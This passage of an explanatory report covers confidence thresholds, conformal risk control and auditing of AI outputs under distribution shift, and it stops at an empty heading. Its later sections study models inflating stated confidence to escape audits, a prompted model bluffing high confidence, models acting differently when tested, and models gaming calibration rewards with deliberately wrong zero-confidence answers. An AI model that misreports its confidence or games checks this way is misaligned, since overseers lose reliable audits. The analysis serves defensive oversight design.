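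| Group C doubles in size and A shrinks by 800 | mix of cases | $0 | $0 |
| The error probability in B rises from 4% to 8% | error rate | $9,000 | $0 |
| The error probability in D falls from 50% to 10% | error rate | $0 | $1,000 |
| 1,000 of A's outputs become a new task with 20% errors | new kind of case | $15,000 | $1,500 |

The new task causes the largest losses. The system now gets 200 of its 1,000 outputs wrong instead of 10, but still reports an error probability of 1%. The 190 extra errors cost $19,000 a day. The company audits none of these outputs under either rule, because their reported error probabilities are among the lowest. Auditing all of them would cost $5,000 and prevent $20,000 of losses.

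Changes in error rates affect a cost threshold and a fixed audit budget differently. When B's error rate rises above the 5% cost threshold, B still ranks below C, so a budget of 500 audits still goes to the right outputs. When D improves, it ranks below C but its error rate stays above 5%, so the cost threshold still selects both groups.

A learned deferral rule compares the model with the auditor, so a change in either can make it wrong. If the rule was trained on auditors who corrected few of the errors in D, and the company then hires specialists who correct most of them, the rule will still send all 500 audits to C. It will still work when the mix of cases changes if its estimates of the benefit of an audit are correct for every kind of case, but a simple rule may fit mainly the common ones. For a new task, there are no past decisions by the model or the auditor to train the rule on.

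### Conformal risk control

A company that wants to keep selective risk below a target can choose its cutoff by conformal risk control, which gives a guarantee without assuming that the scores are calibrated. There are several versions. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses this one:

1. Collect outputs from the deployment, each with a confidence score and a verdict, and fix a list of possible cutoffs.
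2. Start with the strictest cutoff, which releases only the outputs with the highest scores. Find the error rate among the labelled outputs it would release.
3. Add a margin for chance. The cutoff passes if the total is no higher than the target.
4. Move to the next lower cutoff. Stop at the first one that fails, and use the last one that passed.

With $\hat R(\lambda)$ as the error rate above cutoff $\lambda$, $n_\lambda$ as the number of labelled outputs there, and $\alpha$ as the target, the test in its simplest form is

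$$\hat R(\lambda) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n_\lambda}} \;\le\; \alpha.$$

The true error rate among released outputs then exceeds the target with probability at most $\delta$. Suppose $\delta$ and the target are both 10%. With 600 labelled outputs above a cutoff, the margin is 5 percentage points, so the cutoff passes if at most 5% of them are wrong. With fewer than 150 labelled outputs, the margin alone is more than 10 points, so no cutoff can pass. Tighter margins exist and need fewer labels.

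Because the order is fixed, the company can't test 200 cutoffs and pick one that passed by luck. It can end up with a cutoff that is too loose only if the strictest of the too-loose cutoffs passes its test, which has probability at most $\delta$.

The guarantee holds only if old and new outputs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A shift breaks this condition. Even a change in the mix of cases can break it, because it alters the average error rate that the method limits.

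Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this on school science questions. They set cutoffs to keep the error rate at or below 10% on an equal mix of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested them on a mix in which half were hard. The three small models missed the target in 47%, 32% and 15% of trials. The misses were often small, since even the worst model's error rate averaged 9.9%. Without any shift, the method had already missed the target in 9% to 11% of trials. Using a separate cutoff for each difficulty level reduced the misses to 0%, 0% and 11% of trials. A stricter version guarantees the target in every group at once, but it reduced one model's coverage from 85% to 48%.

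### Cutoffs moved to new data

Kotte tested a bigger change with six open language models, setting a cutoff on one dataset and using it on another. Some transfers went from finding names in news text to finding them in social media posts or Wikipedia, and others went from trivia questions to questions people had typed into Google. The released outputs missed the 10% error target in 14 of 16 transfers. The smallest model's error rate was 52% on social media posts. In the two transfers that met the target, the cutoff released almost nothing.

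The new datasets were very hard for these models, with average error rates of 40% to 84%. Suppose the overall error rate is $\mu$ and the deployer withholds a share $w$ of the outputs. At best, everything withheld is wrong, so $\mu \le w + \alpha(1-w)$, which means that

$$w \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

Even with a perfect ranking, the deployer would have to withhold at least 33% of the outputs on the easiest of these datasets and 82% on the hardest to reach a 10% error rate. Kotte also found that for name-finding and question answering, almost no cutoff could pass the test at 10% even when the dataset stayed the same. The 14 misses therefore show how badly a cutoff can fail when the target is nearly out of reach, but they don't indicate a typical failure rate. The deployer can check whether a target is nearly out of reach by estimating the overall error rate on the new data before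 setting a cutoff.

Results in other tests are mixed. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) set cutoffs for a 5% error rate on some collections of image questions and applied them to others, where the error rate often exceeded 5%. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), cutoffs set on one test of factual accuracy in long answers gave results broadly near their targets on another.

A cutoff can also become too strict. When Salem and colleagues applied cutoffs from a harder exam to the science questions, one model released 29% of its answers, compared with 70% with a cutoff set on those questions. The other two models released none. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) reports eight transfers between collections of security alerts. All eight stayed below a 5% target, but in one the system deferred 95.7% of cases.

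A threshold holds in a changed deployment if a given score still corresponds to the same error probability. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), a model answered questions about videos from either 18 frames or 6. With the same cutoff, the error rate among released answers stayed at about 9.3%, while coverage fell from 64% to 54%, because the model became less confident as its evidence got worse. With a score like that, a move to harder cases changes how often each score occurs but leaves the error probability at each score the same.

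### A frozen cutoff that missed its target

A cutoff can miss its target even when the data doesn't shift. Nandakishore (2026), in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, tested a small model that answers fixed questions about cases such as invoices and security incidents. Before fitting anything, he preregistered how he would choose the cutoff and judge the result. He used 200 cases, with five decisions each, to recalibrate the scores and find a cutoff with at most 10% errors. He then applied that cutoff, unchanged, to 200 other cases from the same benchmark.

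The error rate among accepted decisions rose from 9.2% on the first set to 14.0% on the second. In a replication with a newly trained model, it rose from 8.7% to 10.3%. Confidence was still useful, since accepting decisions at random would have made the error rate 6.5 percentage points higher in the main test and 7.6 points higher in the replication.

The second set was no harder than the first. With the model's original ranking and the same coverage, the error rate was 14.3% on the first set and 12.7% on the second. The cutoff missed its target because Nandakishore had recalibrated the scores with isotonic regression and chosen the cutoff on the same 1,000 decisions. The fitted curve had partly overfitted to the errors in those decisions, so the cutoff looked safer than it was. In a later analysis, a simpler recalibration with a single temperature gave an error rate of 10.0% on the second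 set. A rule that required the upper end of a confidence interval for the error rate to be below 10% gave nearly the same result. A company whose cutoff misses its target should therefore check how it chose the cutoff before blaming a change in its customers.

The study has one author and tests one small model on synthetic cases. Its "correct" answers come from another language model, so the error rates measure disagreement with that model. In an exploratory test, Nandakishore also tried the model on a task it had not been trained for, judging 120 claims about 24 invented documents, all of which he wrote himself. The model judged 62% of the claims correctly, compared with 86% of the yes-or-no questions in the benchmark, and no cutoff that accepted any claims met the 10% target.

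### Inputs unlike the training data

On unfamiliar inputs, a classifier's confidence can be high for a purely arithmetical reason. Suppose a classifier knows only cats and dogs, but some of the photographs show other animals. The true probabilities for two blurry photographs are as follows:

| | Cat | Dog | Another animal | Classifier's confidence in "cat" | True probability that "cat" is right |
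| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph 1 | 48% | 32% | 20% | 60% | 48% |
| Photograph 2 | 9% | 1% | 90% | 90% | 9% |

The classifier must divide 100% between cat and dog, so it reports 9/(9 + 1) = 90% for the second photograph. A confidence threshold would send the first photograph to audit before the second, although the second answer is far more likely to be wrong. Chow's rule would make the right choice with the true error probabilities, but the classifier estimates them by assuming that every photograph shows a cat or a dog.

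Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, prove that no fixed confidence threshold is always right in such cases. If every known class is equally likely, for example, the classifier's confidence is the same for all inputs, however likely each one is to belong to an unknown class. They derive the best rule for a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which is to reject when

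$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,\bigl(1-\max_y p_{\text{in}}(y\mid x)\bigr) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{in}}$ is the cost of rejecting a familiar input and $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of releasing an unfamiliar one. The first term contains the classifier's error probability for familiar inputs. The fraction is large when an input is much more typical of unfamiliar inputs than of familiar ones. Without the second term, the formula reduces to Chow's rule.

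Nobody knows $P_{\text{out}}$ in advance. One proposed method replaces the fraction with an existing score for how unusual an input is, and needs only familiar data. The other also learns from a sample that mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Neither needs verdicts on the unfamiliar inputs, but the deployer must still decide how much weight to give unfamiliarity.

Suppose the company in the running example had a detector that flagged 90% of the new task's outputs and 5% of the others in group A. It would flag 900 + 250 = 1,150 outputs, of which about 16% would be wrong. Auditing them would cost $5,750 and prevent about $18,250 of losses, for a net gain of about $12,500. On days without the new task, the detector would flag 300 ordinary outputs in A, at a net cost of $1,200. The gain from one day with the new task would therefore cover the net cost of about ten days without it.

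A detector can't catch a change in the right answers if the inputs look the same as before. If the company raised its prices and the model kept quoting the old ones, customers' questions would still look familiar. Even when the inputs visibly change, the model's confidence may not fall enough to reflect the loss of accuracy. When Nandakishore removed the message thread from customer-service cases, accuracy fell from 80% to 33%, but average confidence fell by only 11 percentage points.

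### Rare kinds of case

Chow's rule can handle rare cases badly even when the estimated error probabilities are right. Suppose that one day 1,000 customer messages look alike to a system that sorts them by topic, but 960 are billing questions and 40 are fraud reports. The system labels them all as billing questions and correctly estimates a 4% chance of error for each. That is below the 5% cutoff, so the company releases them without an audit. If 50 fraud reports arrive in total that day, at least four in five go to the wrong department.

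Leaving the messages unaudited is the cheapest policy if every error costs $100, because auditing them would cost $5,000 and prevent $4,000 of losses. If misdirecting a fraud report costs more than $125, the general form of Chow's rule, which allows errors to have different costs, would require auditing the messages. A deployer may also want similar error rates for all kinds of customers, which is a different goal from minimizing total cost.

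Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, study a measure that reflects this goal. The balanced error is the average of the error rates in $K$ groups of classes, counting only released cases:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{released, true class in group } k)$$

In a collection of photographs where some classes had 20 or fewer training images, Chow's rule gave much higher error rates for the rare classes than for the common ones. The best rule for the balanced error gives more weight to classes with few released cases, but the number released depends in turn on the rule. The paper's method finds weights and a rule that are consistent with each other, without retraining the model. It starts with initial weights, applies the rule to labelled cases, counts how many are released from each class, updates the weights, and repeats.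 This requires audit verdicts from every class, including the rare ones. If fraud reports are 0.5% of messages, finding 50 by random selection would take about 10,000 audits.

When a rare class becomes more common, a score can also stop matching the error probability. If the number of fraud reports doubled, about 80 of 1,040 similar messages would be fraud reports, and the error probability would be 7.7%. The company should then audit these messages, but their score would still be 4%.

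### Keeping the cutoff up to date

An adaptive threshold becomes slightly stricter after a verdict that a released output was wrong, and slightly looser after any other verdict. Kotte tried an adaptive method on the same 16 transfers and again missed the target in 14. But the paper's update formula has the wrong sign. It lowers the required confidence after an error and so releases more outputs. The results look like what such a formula would produce. In several runs the method released at least 95% of outputs, with about half of them wrong, and in two runs it released nothing. These results are therefore weak evidence against adaptive thresholds that become stricter after errors.

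Even a correct version usually controls released errors as a share of all outputs. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) distinguishes this from the error rate among released outputs. If a system keeps released errors at 10% of all outputs but releases only a fifth of its outputs, half of the released outputs can be wrong. A correct version also needs a verdict on every released output. In the running example that would be 9,000 a day, so the company would have to audit everything. The company could instead update the threshold from a random sample of released outputs, but the threshold would respond more slowly.

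Kotte also tested a monitor that receives verdicts on every input, whether the output is released or withheld, and releases outputs only while the evidence indicates that the error target is being met. It never missed the target in the 16 transfers. Where the overall error rate was already below the target, it still released 65% to 97% of outputs. A company that audits what it withholds already has the verdicts on withheld outputs, and it can audit a random sample of released outputs to get some of the others.

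Periodic re-estimation needs far fewer labels. Salem and colleagues set the cutoff using only labels from the science questions, then measured how many of one model's answers to those questions they could release at a target of 10%.

| New labels | Coverage |
| --- | --- |
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 250 | 68% |
| 500 | 70% |

Twenty-five labels are too few because, even with no errors, it takes 29 to show at 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%. Adding the old exam's labels to 500 new ones reduced coverage to 42%, so old data can make a cutoff worse. Wrong verdicts can also reduce coverage. In a separate test, flipping 5% of them at random reduced it from 85% to 57%, and flipping 10% reduced it to under 9%.

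The company in the running example needs less data to decide whether to audit the new task. Twenty audits of the task's outputs would find about 4 errors, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 42% for the error rate, which is entirely above the 5% cutoff. At 50 random audits a day in group A, the company would have 20 from the new task in under three days. But it must record which task each output belongs to, because the error rate in A as a whole has risen only to 4.2%, which is still below the cutoff.

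A model update or a new prompt can change every score at once. When Salem and colleagues asked a model to reason step by step but kept the old cutoff, the error rate among released answers rose from 7% to 20%, twice the target. A new cutoff, which they say requires a few hundred labelled examples, brought the error rate back to 7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. Rewording the prompt in formal language had almost no effect. A deployer can't easily tell in advance which changes are harmless, so it should test the cutoff after each one.

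After an update, the company should focus its extra checks on the groups it releases unaudited, since its usual audits already cover C and D. Before launch, it could run the new version on recent inputs and audit 500 of the outputs in B, which would be enough to reveal a doubling of B's error probability. These audits would cost $2,500, about a quarter of what the company would lose each day by releasing B unaudited if that probability had doubled.

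## What happens when the model can influence its own score

Chow's proof assumes that moving the cutoff leaves the scores unchanged. This assumption fails if the developer's training rewards outputs for clearing the cutoff. Suppose this training led the model in the running example to report 95% confidence in group C, where it is right 85% of the time. The company would stop auditing that group and lose $8,000 a day. Recalibrating the scores would help only until the next round of training.

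### How training raises confidence

Suppose a model gives the same answer five times, with stated confidence of 90%, 92%, 94%, 96% and 98%. With a 95% cutoff, only the last two are released without an audit. The developer counts released outputs as completed work and trains the model to produce more like them. The original five average 94% confidence, but the two rewarded examples average 97%, so training raises the model's stated confidence even though the answer hasn't changed. This can happen even if the model doesn't know about the cutoff and isn't trying to avoid audits.

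Lovén, Do and colleagues produced this effect without any training, just by selecting among a model's answers (*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, 2026). Qwen-2.5-7B gave up to 32 answers to each of 100 questions on arithmetic, facts and programming. The researchers calculated each answer's confidence score from its token probabilities rather than asking the model to state one. For each question, a selection rule then kept the answer with the highest sum of two rewards, one for a score close to the verdict (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and one for a score above a cutoff.

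Without the reward for clearing the cutoff, selecting from 32 answers halved the Brier score compared with taking a single answer. When that reward had four times the weight of the reward for accuracy, the Brier score was 41% higher than without it. With a cutoff of 0.7, on questions that the model answered correctly less than 70% of the time, 66% of the selected answers scored between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% of unselected ones. But a reward that large outweighs the biggest possible loss of accuracy, so selection was bound to favor any answer that cleared the cutoff over any that didn't. The experiment illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is in ordinary training.

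Gradual training also tends to raise confidence. Suppose a model starts out calibrated and its reports vary slightly at random. A report slightly too high loses as much accuracy reward as one too low by the same amount, so the accuracy reward doesn't shift confidence on average. But the higher report is more likely to win approval, so the average update raises confidence. Lovén and colleagues prove this for the Brier score when the variation is symmetric and follows a common type of distribution, such as a bell curve. If the cutoff is sharp and far above the true probability, small variations may never reach it, and the model can remain calibrated.

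Training can raise a model's confidence even when the reward does not depend on confidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. Its average confidence on a competition test rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy also improved, but the average amount by which confidence exceeded accuracy rose from 31 to 36 percentage points. Confidence rises partly because the expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one correct response. Training therefore pushes token probabilities towards 100%, and they can stay high on new questions that the model gets wrong.

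### Two payments for one report

A developer might try to prevent inflation by also rewarding the model for accurate reports. The usual method is a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected reward only for reporting one's true belief. For example, the developer could subtract the Brier score from the model's reward. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows what happens when the same report also determines whether the model may act without a check.

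Let $q$ be the true probability that an output is correct and $r$ the model's report. The expected Brier loss is

$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = (r-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Only the first term depends on the report, so a false report costs $(r-q)^2$. Let $\beta$ be the weight on this loss, $\gamma$ the reward for approval and $a(r)$ the probability that report $r$ wins approval. Apart from terms that don't depend on the report, the expected reward is

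$$\gamma\,a(r) - \beta\,(r-q)^2.$$

Suppose the deployer releases every output whose reported probability of being correct is at least $b$. When the true probability $q$ is below $b$, the model does better by reporting $b$ than $q$ if $(b-q)^2 < \gamma/\beta$. If $\gamma/\beta$ is 0.04, the best report can be up to 20 percentage points too high. A deployer who set the threshold at 60%, intending to release only outputs at least that likely to be correct, would also release those between 40% and 60%.

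In the running example, the company wants to release outputs that are at least 95% likely to be correct. With a bar at 95% and a ratio of 0.04, it would release everything above 75%, including group C. If the ratio exceeded about 0.2, it would also release group D. It would then audit nothing and lose $40,000 a day, as it would without scores.

The deployer can't keep reports honest by choosing a more gradual approval rule. If the probability of approval rose linearly with the report, the model would shift every report by the same amount under the Brier score, except near 0% and 100%, and the deployer could subtract the shift. But a linear rule can't release every output above the break-even probability and none below it. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that any rule that does so gives the model a reason to report falsely on some outputs.

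### The reserve report

The deployer can still make the right decisions by setting the bar higher. Lovén and Tarkoma define the reserve report $r_0$ as the bar at which a false report costs a borderline output exactly as much as approval is worth. For the Brier score, with break-even probability $q_{\min}$,

$$(r_0-q_{\min})^2 = \frac{\gamma}{\beta}, \quad\text{so}\quad r_0 = q_{\min} + \sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{\beta}}.$$

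The reserve is 0.8 when the break-even probability is 0.6 and the ratio is 0.04. The next table gives the best report for several outputs when approval is worth 0.04.

| True probability of being correct | Cost of reporting 80% | Best report | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.090 | 50% | audit |
| 59% | 0.044 | 59% | audit |
| 61% | 0.036 | 80% | release |
| 70% | 0.010 | 80% | release |
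| 90% | not needed | 90% | release |

The deployer releases exactly the outputs that are at least 60% likely to be correct, although many of the reports are false. The bar doesn't depend on how many outputs there are at each level of risk, and it doesn't have to be sharp. In this example, the probability of release could rise in a straight line from 0 at a report of 70% to 1 at 80%. With a flatter line, the deployer would make some wrong decisions about borderline outputs, but these would do very little harm if the line were only slightly flatter.

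The formula depends on how the developer calculates the Brier score. Some versions add the squared errors for "correct" and "wrong", which doubles the penalty for every false report. With the same weights, the reserve would be about 0.74. It would be about 0.73 with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

No report can exceed 100%, so a reserve exists under the Brier score only if

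$$\frac{\gamma}{\beta} \le (1-q_{\min})^2.$$

The ratio can be as high as 0.16 when the break-even probability is 0.6. At the running example's 0.95, it must not exceed 0.0025, so accuracy needs at least 400 times the weight of approval. The company in the example can tolerate a somewhat higher ratio because it has no outputs between 85% and 96%. A bar at 100% would keep group C out as long as the ratio was below 0.0225. A deployment with outputs at every level of risk would have to meet the stricter limit of 0.0025.

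The logarithmic score makes high bars much easier to enforce, because the penalty for a wrong answer given with 100% confidence is unlimited. This means a reserve exists at any ratio. With a break-even probability of 0.95 and a ratio of 0.04, the logarithmic score has a reserve of about 99%, while the Brier score has none.

If no reserve exists, the deployer can make approval less valuable by granting it only some of the time. Suppose the ratio in the running example is 0.04 under the Brier score. Releasing a random 56% of the outputs reported at 100% and auditing the rest would be just enough to keep group C's reports truthful. But the company would pay for almost 5,000 audits a day, and its total cost would be about $34,900, compared with $31,000 if it let group C through.

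The reserve also has two practical weaknesses. First, the deployer must know the ratio, which depends on how the developer trained the model. If the deployer set the bar at 80% for a ratio of 0.04 but the true ratio was 0.09, it would release outputs that are only 50% likely to be correct. Second, the reports lose information, because the model reports 80% for an output whose true probability is 61% and also for one whose true probability is 79%. A doctor reading that number would be misled, and a company that later wanted to release only outputs above 70% couldn't tell the two apart.

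A developer who controls the whole reward has a simpler option, which is to remove the reward for approval during training. Lovén and Tarkoma show that subtracting exactly $\gamma$ whenever an output wins approval makes honest reporting optimal again. A company that buys a finished model can't make this change.

### The Confidence Game

Reputation might discourage false reports without any change to the reward, since a model that often fails after claiming high confidence will lose its users' trust. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analyse this with a two-round game in *The Confidence Game*. In each round, an AI agent gets a task that is either easy (85% chance of success) or hard (15%). Only the agent learns which, and it reports high or low confidence. A user then either delegates the task for a fee of 0.10 or does it herself at a cost of 0.50. A completed task is worth 1 to her,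 so delegation is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 60%.

The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how often it gets easy tasks. A strategic agent maximises its fees. The user must delegate to see whether the agent succeeds, and she updates her beliefs about the agent before the second round.

Honest reporting is not an equilibrium of this game, because a strategic agent could gain by misreporting. If the user expected every report to be honest, she would take each high report as proof that the task was easy. If the task then failed, she would blame bad luck, since easy tasks fail 15% of the time. The agent could therefore claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation for honesty.

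Concern for reputation can reduce bluffing but doesn't eliminate it. If the user would still trust the agent after a failure, the agent's best strategy is to bluff on every hard task, however much it values the second round. It should bluff only some of the time if one failure could lose the user's trust and it values the second round enough.

Arghal and colleagues then put OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in the agent's position and told it the true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, which it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy ones. Where the theory predicts bluffing on every hard task, the model bluffed on 72%, partly because it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at 68% on average.

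The experimenters supplied the incentives. In the prompt, they told the model that it was a strategic agent and that such an agent's reports need not be true, and they instructed it to maximise its payoff. The result shows that this model can follow an incentive to bluff, but not that it has such an incentive in ordinary use.

The model also overstated its confidence more in the game when it had to estimate its own chances of being correct. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points when simply asked, and by 19 points inside the game. The scores also became less useful for ranking outputs. Average confidence was 29 points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones outside the game, but only 14 points higher inside it. Among answers with at least 90% confidence, accuracy was 87% outside the game and 74% inside it. A deployer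 could test for this by asking for confidence on the same questions with and without consequences for the model.

Using the model's bluffing rates, Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who believes the model's reports would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. About 71% of that loss comes from information the reports no longer contain, so even a user who knew exactly how often the model bluffed would lose about 48% of the possible gains. These figures depend on the prompt. Other wordings led to larger losses, up to 85%.

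A strategic agent is in an even better position under a confidence threshold for audits than in the game. In the game, the user delegates after a high report and then sees any failure. But a company that audits only low-confidence outputs may never learn of an error in a high-confidence one.

### Auditing self-reports

Economists study a closely related problem called costly state verification, after a model that Robert Townsend published in 1979. A borrower knows how much profit a project made, but the lender can find out only by paying for an audit. The borrower is therefore tempted to claim a low profit and repay less. An ordinary loan requires a fixed repayment, and the lender audits only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay it. Any false claim that would save the borrower money therefore leads to an audit.

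A confidence threshold does the opposite. The profitable lie is to claim high confidence, and the company never audits the outputs that make this claim. To deter the lie, it has to audit some of them at random. Let $\pi$ be the probability of such an audit, $F$ the penalty for a lie it exposes and $g$ the gain from lying. If the liar keeps the gain even when caught, lying doesn't pay when

$$\pi F > g.$$

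If auditors check one output in 60 at random, the penalty must be more than 60 times the gain to deter the model. Rarer audits can deter just as well if the penalty is proportionally larger, so random auditing can work with few checks. The same audits would also measure the error rate among confident outputs.

This condition assumes that an audit exposes the lie. A tax inspector can often establish how much someone really earned, but an auditor of AI outputs usually learns only whether the output is right. An output honestly reported at 99% confidence may still be wrong. The company must therefore penalise confident errors, and it will sometimes penalise honest reports as a result.

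The right penalty can still separate good claims from bad ones. Suppose an output with error probability $p$ gains $g$ by claiming high confidence, and a random audit after release leads to a penalty $F$ if the output is wrong. The expected reward for the claim is $g - \pi p F$, so it pays only when

$$p < \frac{g}{\pi F}.$$

This builds Chow's rule into the model's reward. For a cutoff of 5%, the company needs $\pi F = 20g$. The model then gains $g$ by claiming high confidence in a group B output and risks an average penalty of only $0.8g$, so it benefits from making the claim. In group C the average penalty is $3g$, which exceeds the gain. If the company audits one output in 60 at random, the penalty must be 1,200 times the gain. Auditing the 9,000 outputs in A and B at that rate would cost $750 a day, far less than the $8,000 that false reports in C would cost.

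Random audits deter misbehaviour only if the model can't predict which outputs the company will check, but some models behave differently when they detect a test.

### What a penalty means for a model

A fine deters a taxpayer because the taxpayer wants to keep the money. The nearest equivalent for a model is a lower reward in training, which changes the model's behaviour only if the developer uses the audit results in training. Failed audits don't change the scores given by a deployed model with fixed parameters, unless someone puts the results into its prompt.

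Even in training, a very large penalty may not have the intended effect. A common algorithm, GRPO, generates several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one of eight answers incurs a penalty and the other seven earn equal rewards, the penalised answer gets a value of about −2.6 and each of the others about 0.4, whether the penalty is 12 or 1,200 times the gain. In groups without a penalty, the same division magnifies even a tiny reward for approval. A developer using this algorithm therefore couldn't make up for rare audits with large penalties. Tan, Lin and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation when they trained models to report confidence in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026).

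A company that can't train the model could describe the penalty in the prompt, but stating the costs improved GPT-5-mini's decisions in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's study and not in Wang and colleagues'.

If the company finds too many confident errors, it could also withdraw the model's permission to act without an audit. This would protect the company even if the model never changes. Lovén and Tarkoma suggest that the threat of withdrawal could also reduce inflation by making approval less valuable, but they leave open what happens when the model and the deployer interact repeatedly. Small exaggerations would still be hard to punish, because the number of verdicts needed to detect an exaggeration is inversely proportional to the square of its size. Detecting one of 2 percentage points takes about 25 times as many verdicts as detecting one of 10 points.

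The ordinary economic argument applies more directly to the developer, which has revenue to lose and decides how to train the model. A contract could require the developer to pay for confident errors found in random audits. That would give the developer a reason to train for accurate scores, although the company would still need enough audits to prove its case.

### Scores from a separate predictor

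Another way to remove the incentive is to take the score from a different model. Lovén and colleagues propose a critic that estimates the probability that the working model's output is correct. The critic's developer rewards it only for accurate estimates, not for approvals, so its best strategy is to report honestly. Some coding tools already separate the two roles by placing a second model between the agent and the person, though that model mainly judges whether an action is safe or authorised.

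The proof assumes that the critic has all the relevant information that the working model has. If it has less, its score can accurately reflect the information it has but still group risky and safe outputs together. Deployers also can't judge a critic by its calibration alone. A critic with a very low Brier loss may still misplace many outputs near the cutoff, because halving the random errors in its estimates reduces the Brier loss they add by three quarters but only halves the share of outputs that land on the wrong side of the cutoff.

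Separation also fails if the developer rewards the working model for passing the critic. Training would then favour outputs that look correct to the critic, for example by omitting signs of doubt. The working model could therefore influence its score through its text, even without reporting any confidence. Lovén and colleagues' proof excludes this by assuming that the working model always chooses the best action. To keep this assumption realistic, the developer should leave the critic's score out of the working model's reward. The developer should also keep testing the critic on randomly audited outputs, since changes in the working model can make the critic less accurate.

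### Rewards for calibration

A developer can instead train the working model to give accurate scores. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give 1 point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier loss of the stated confidence. If an answer has probability $q$ of being correct and the model reports $q$, the expected reward is

$$q - q(1-q) = q^2.$$

The expected reward is higher for answers that are more likely to be correct, so it encourages both accuracy and honest confidence. Without the point for correctness, the expected reward would be $-q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability that the answer is correct. This is highest when the model is certain that its answer is right or certain that it is wrong, so a model could get the maximum reward by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence.

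Tan and colleagues showed that small models learn this trick. They trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on questions about supplied texts, two of which they had removed at random. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly after training.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 63% | 42% | 20% |
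| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Brier loss only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the Brier loss counts double, the expected reward for an honest attempt is $2q^2 - q$, which is negative if $q$ is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of zero, so it scores higher on hard questions. The trained models sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A confidence threshold would send such outputs to audit, so they would do little direct harm, but the company would lose answers that could have been right and pay for more audits.

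The correctness-only reward preserved accuracy but produced the most overconfident models. Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, which suits a company with a high cutoff. Models trained with these rewards were generally less overconfident, though one reward reduced accuracy on easy questions in a mathematics collection from 53% to 33%.

None of these rewards removes the effect of rewarding approval separately. Tan and colleagues' results limit the weight of the Brier loss to the weight of correctness, and Lovén and Tarkoma's limit the approval reward to 0.0025 of the weight of the Brier loss when the break-even probability is 95%. Together, these limits imply that the approval reward can be at most 1/400 of the reward for a correct answer. Tan and colleagues also describe a safe version of the logarithmic score, which has a weight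 of about 0.19 and keeps reports between roughly 0.5% and 99.5%. With that version, the approval reward could be larger, at about 1.4% of the reward for a correct answer.

Ma and colleagues argue that a single reward for the whole response also makes training harder. In an overconfident model, changes that raise accuracy tend to raise confidence too, while better calibration requires lower confidence. Their method therefore uses the reward for correctness to train only how the model writes its reasoning and answer, and the reward for calibration to train only how it writes the confidence figure.

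The calibration reward depends partly on the share of correct answers among several attempts at the same question. The error of a confidence report is its absolute distance from the result it is compared with. If an answer is right 70% of the time and reports are compared with single verdicts, reporting 70% gives an average error of 0.42, but reporting 100% gives only 0.30. If reports are compared with the share of correct attempts instead, 70% is the best report. Tan and colleagues object that the method isn't a proper scoring rule and so doesn't guarantee calibrated reports.

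On five mathematics tests, the method reduced calibration error from 43.5 percentage points in the original Qwen3-8B to 12.8. It improved accuracy as much as the correctness-only reward did, and accuracy was 4.3% higher than with Damani and colleagues' combined reward. These results show that training can correct ordinary overconfidence. But the experiments did not reward the model for getting its outputs approved, so they don't show whether its scores would stay accurate if it were rewarded for avoiding an audit.

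## Whether auditors correct the cases they are sent

Most of the calculations so far assume that auditors find and correct every error. If they corrected only half, each audit in the running example would prevent half as much loss, and the break-even error probability would double from 5% to 10%. If they corrected fewer than a third of the errors in group C, the company would do better to stop auditing that group. The best evidence on how well people do this work comes from medicine, where biopsies and later diagnoses reveal many mistakes.

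### The Swedish screening trial

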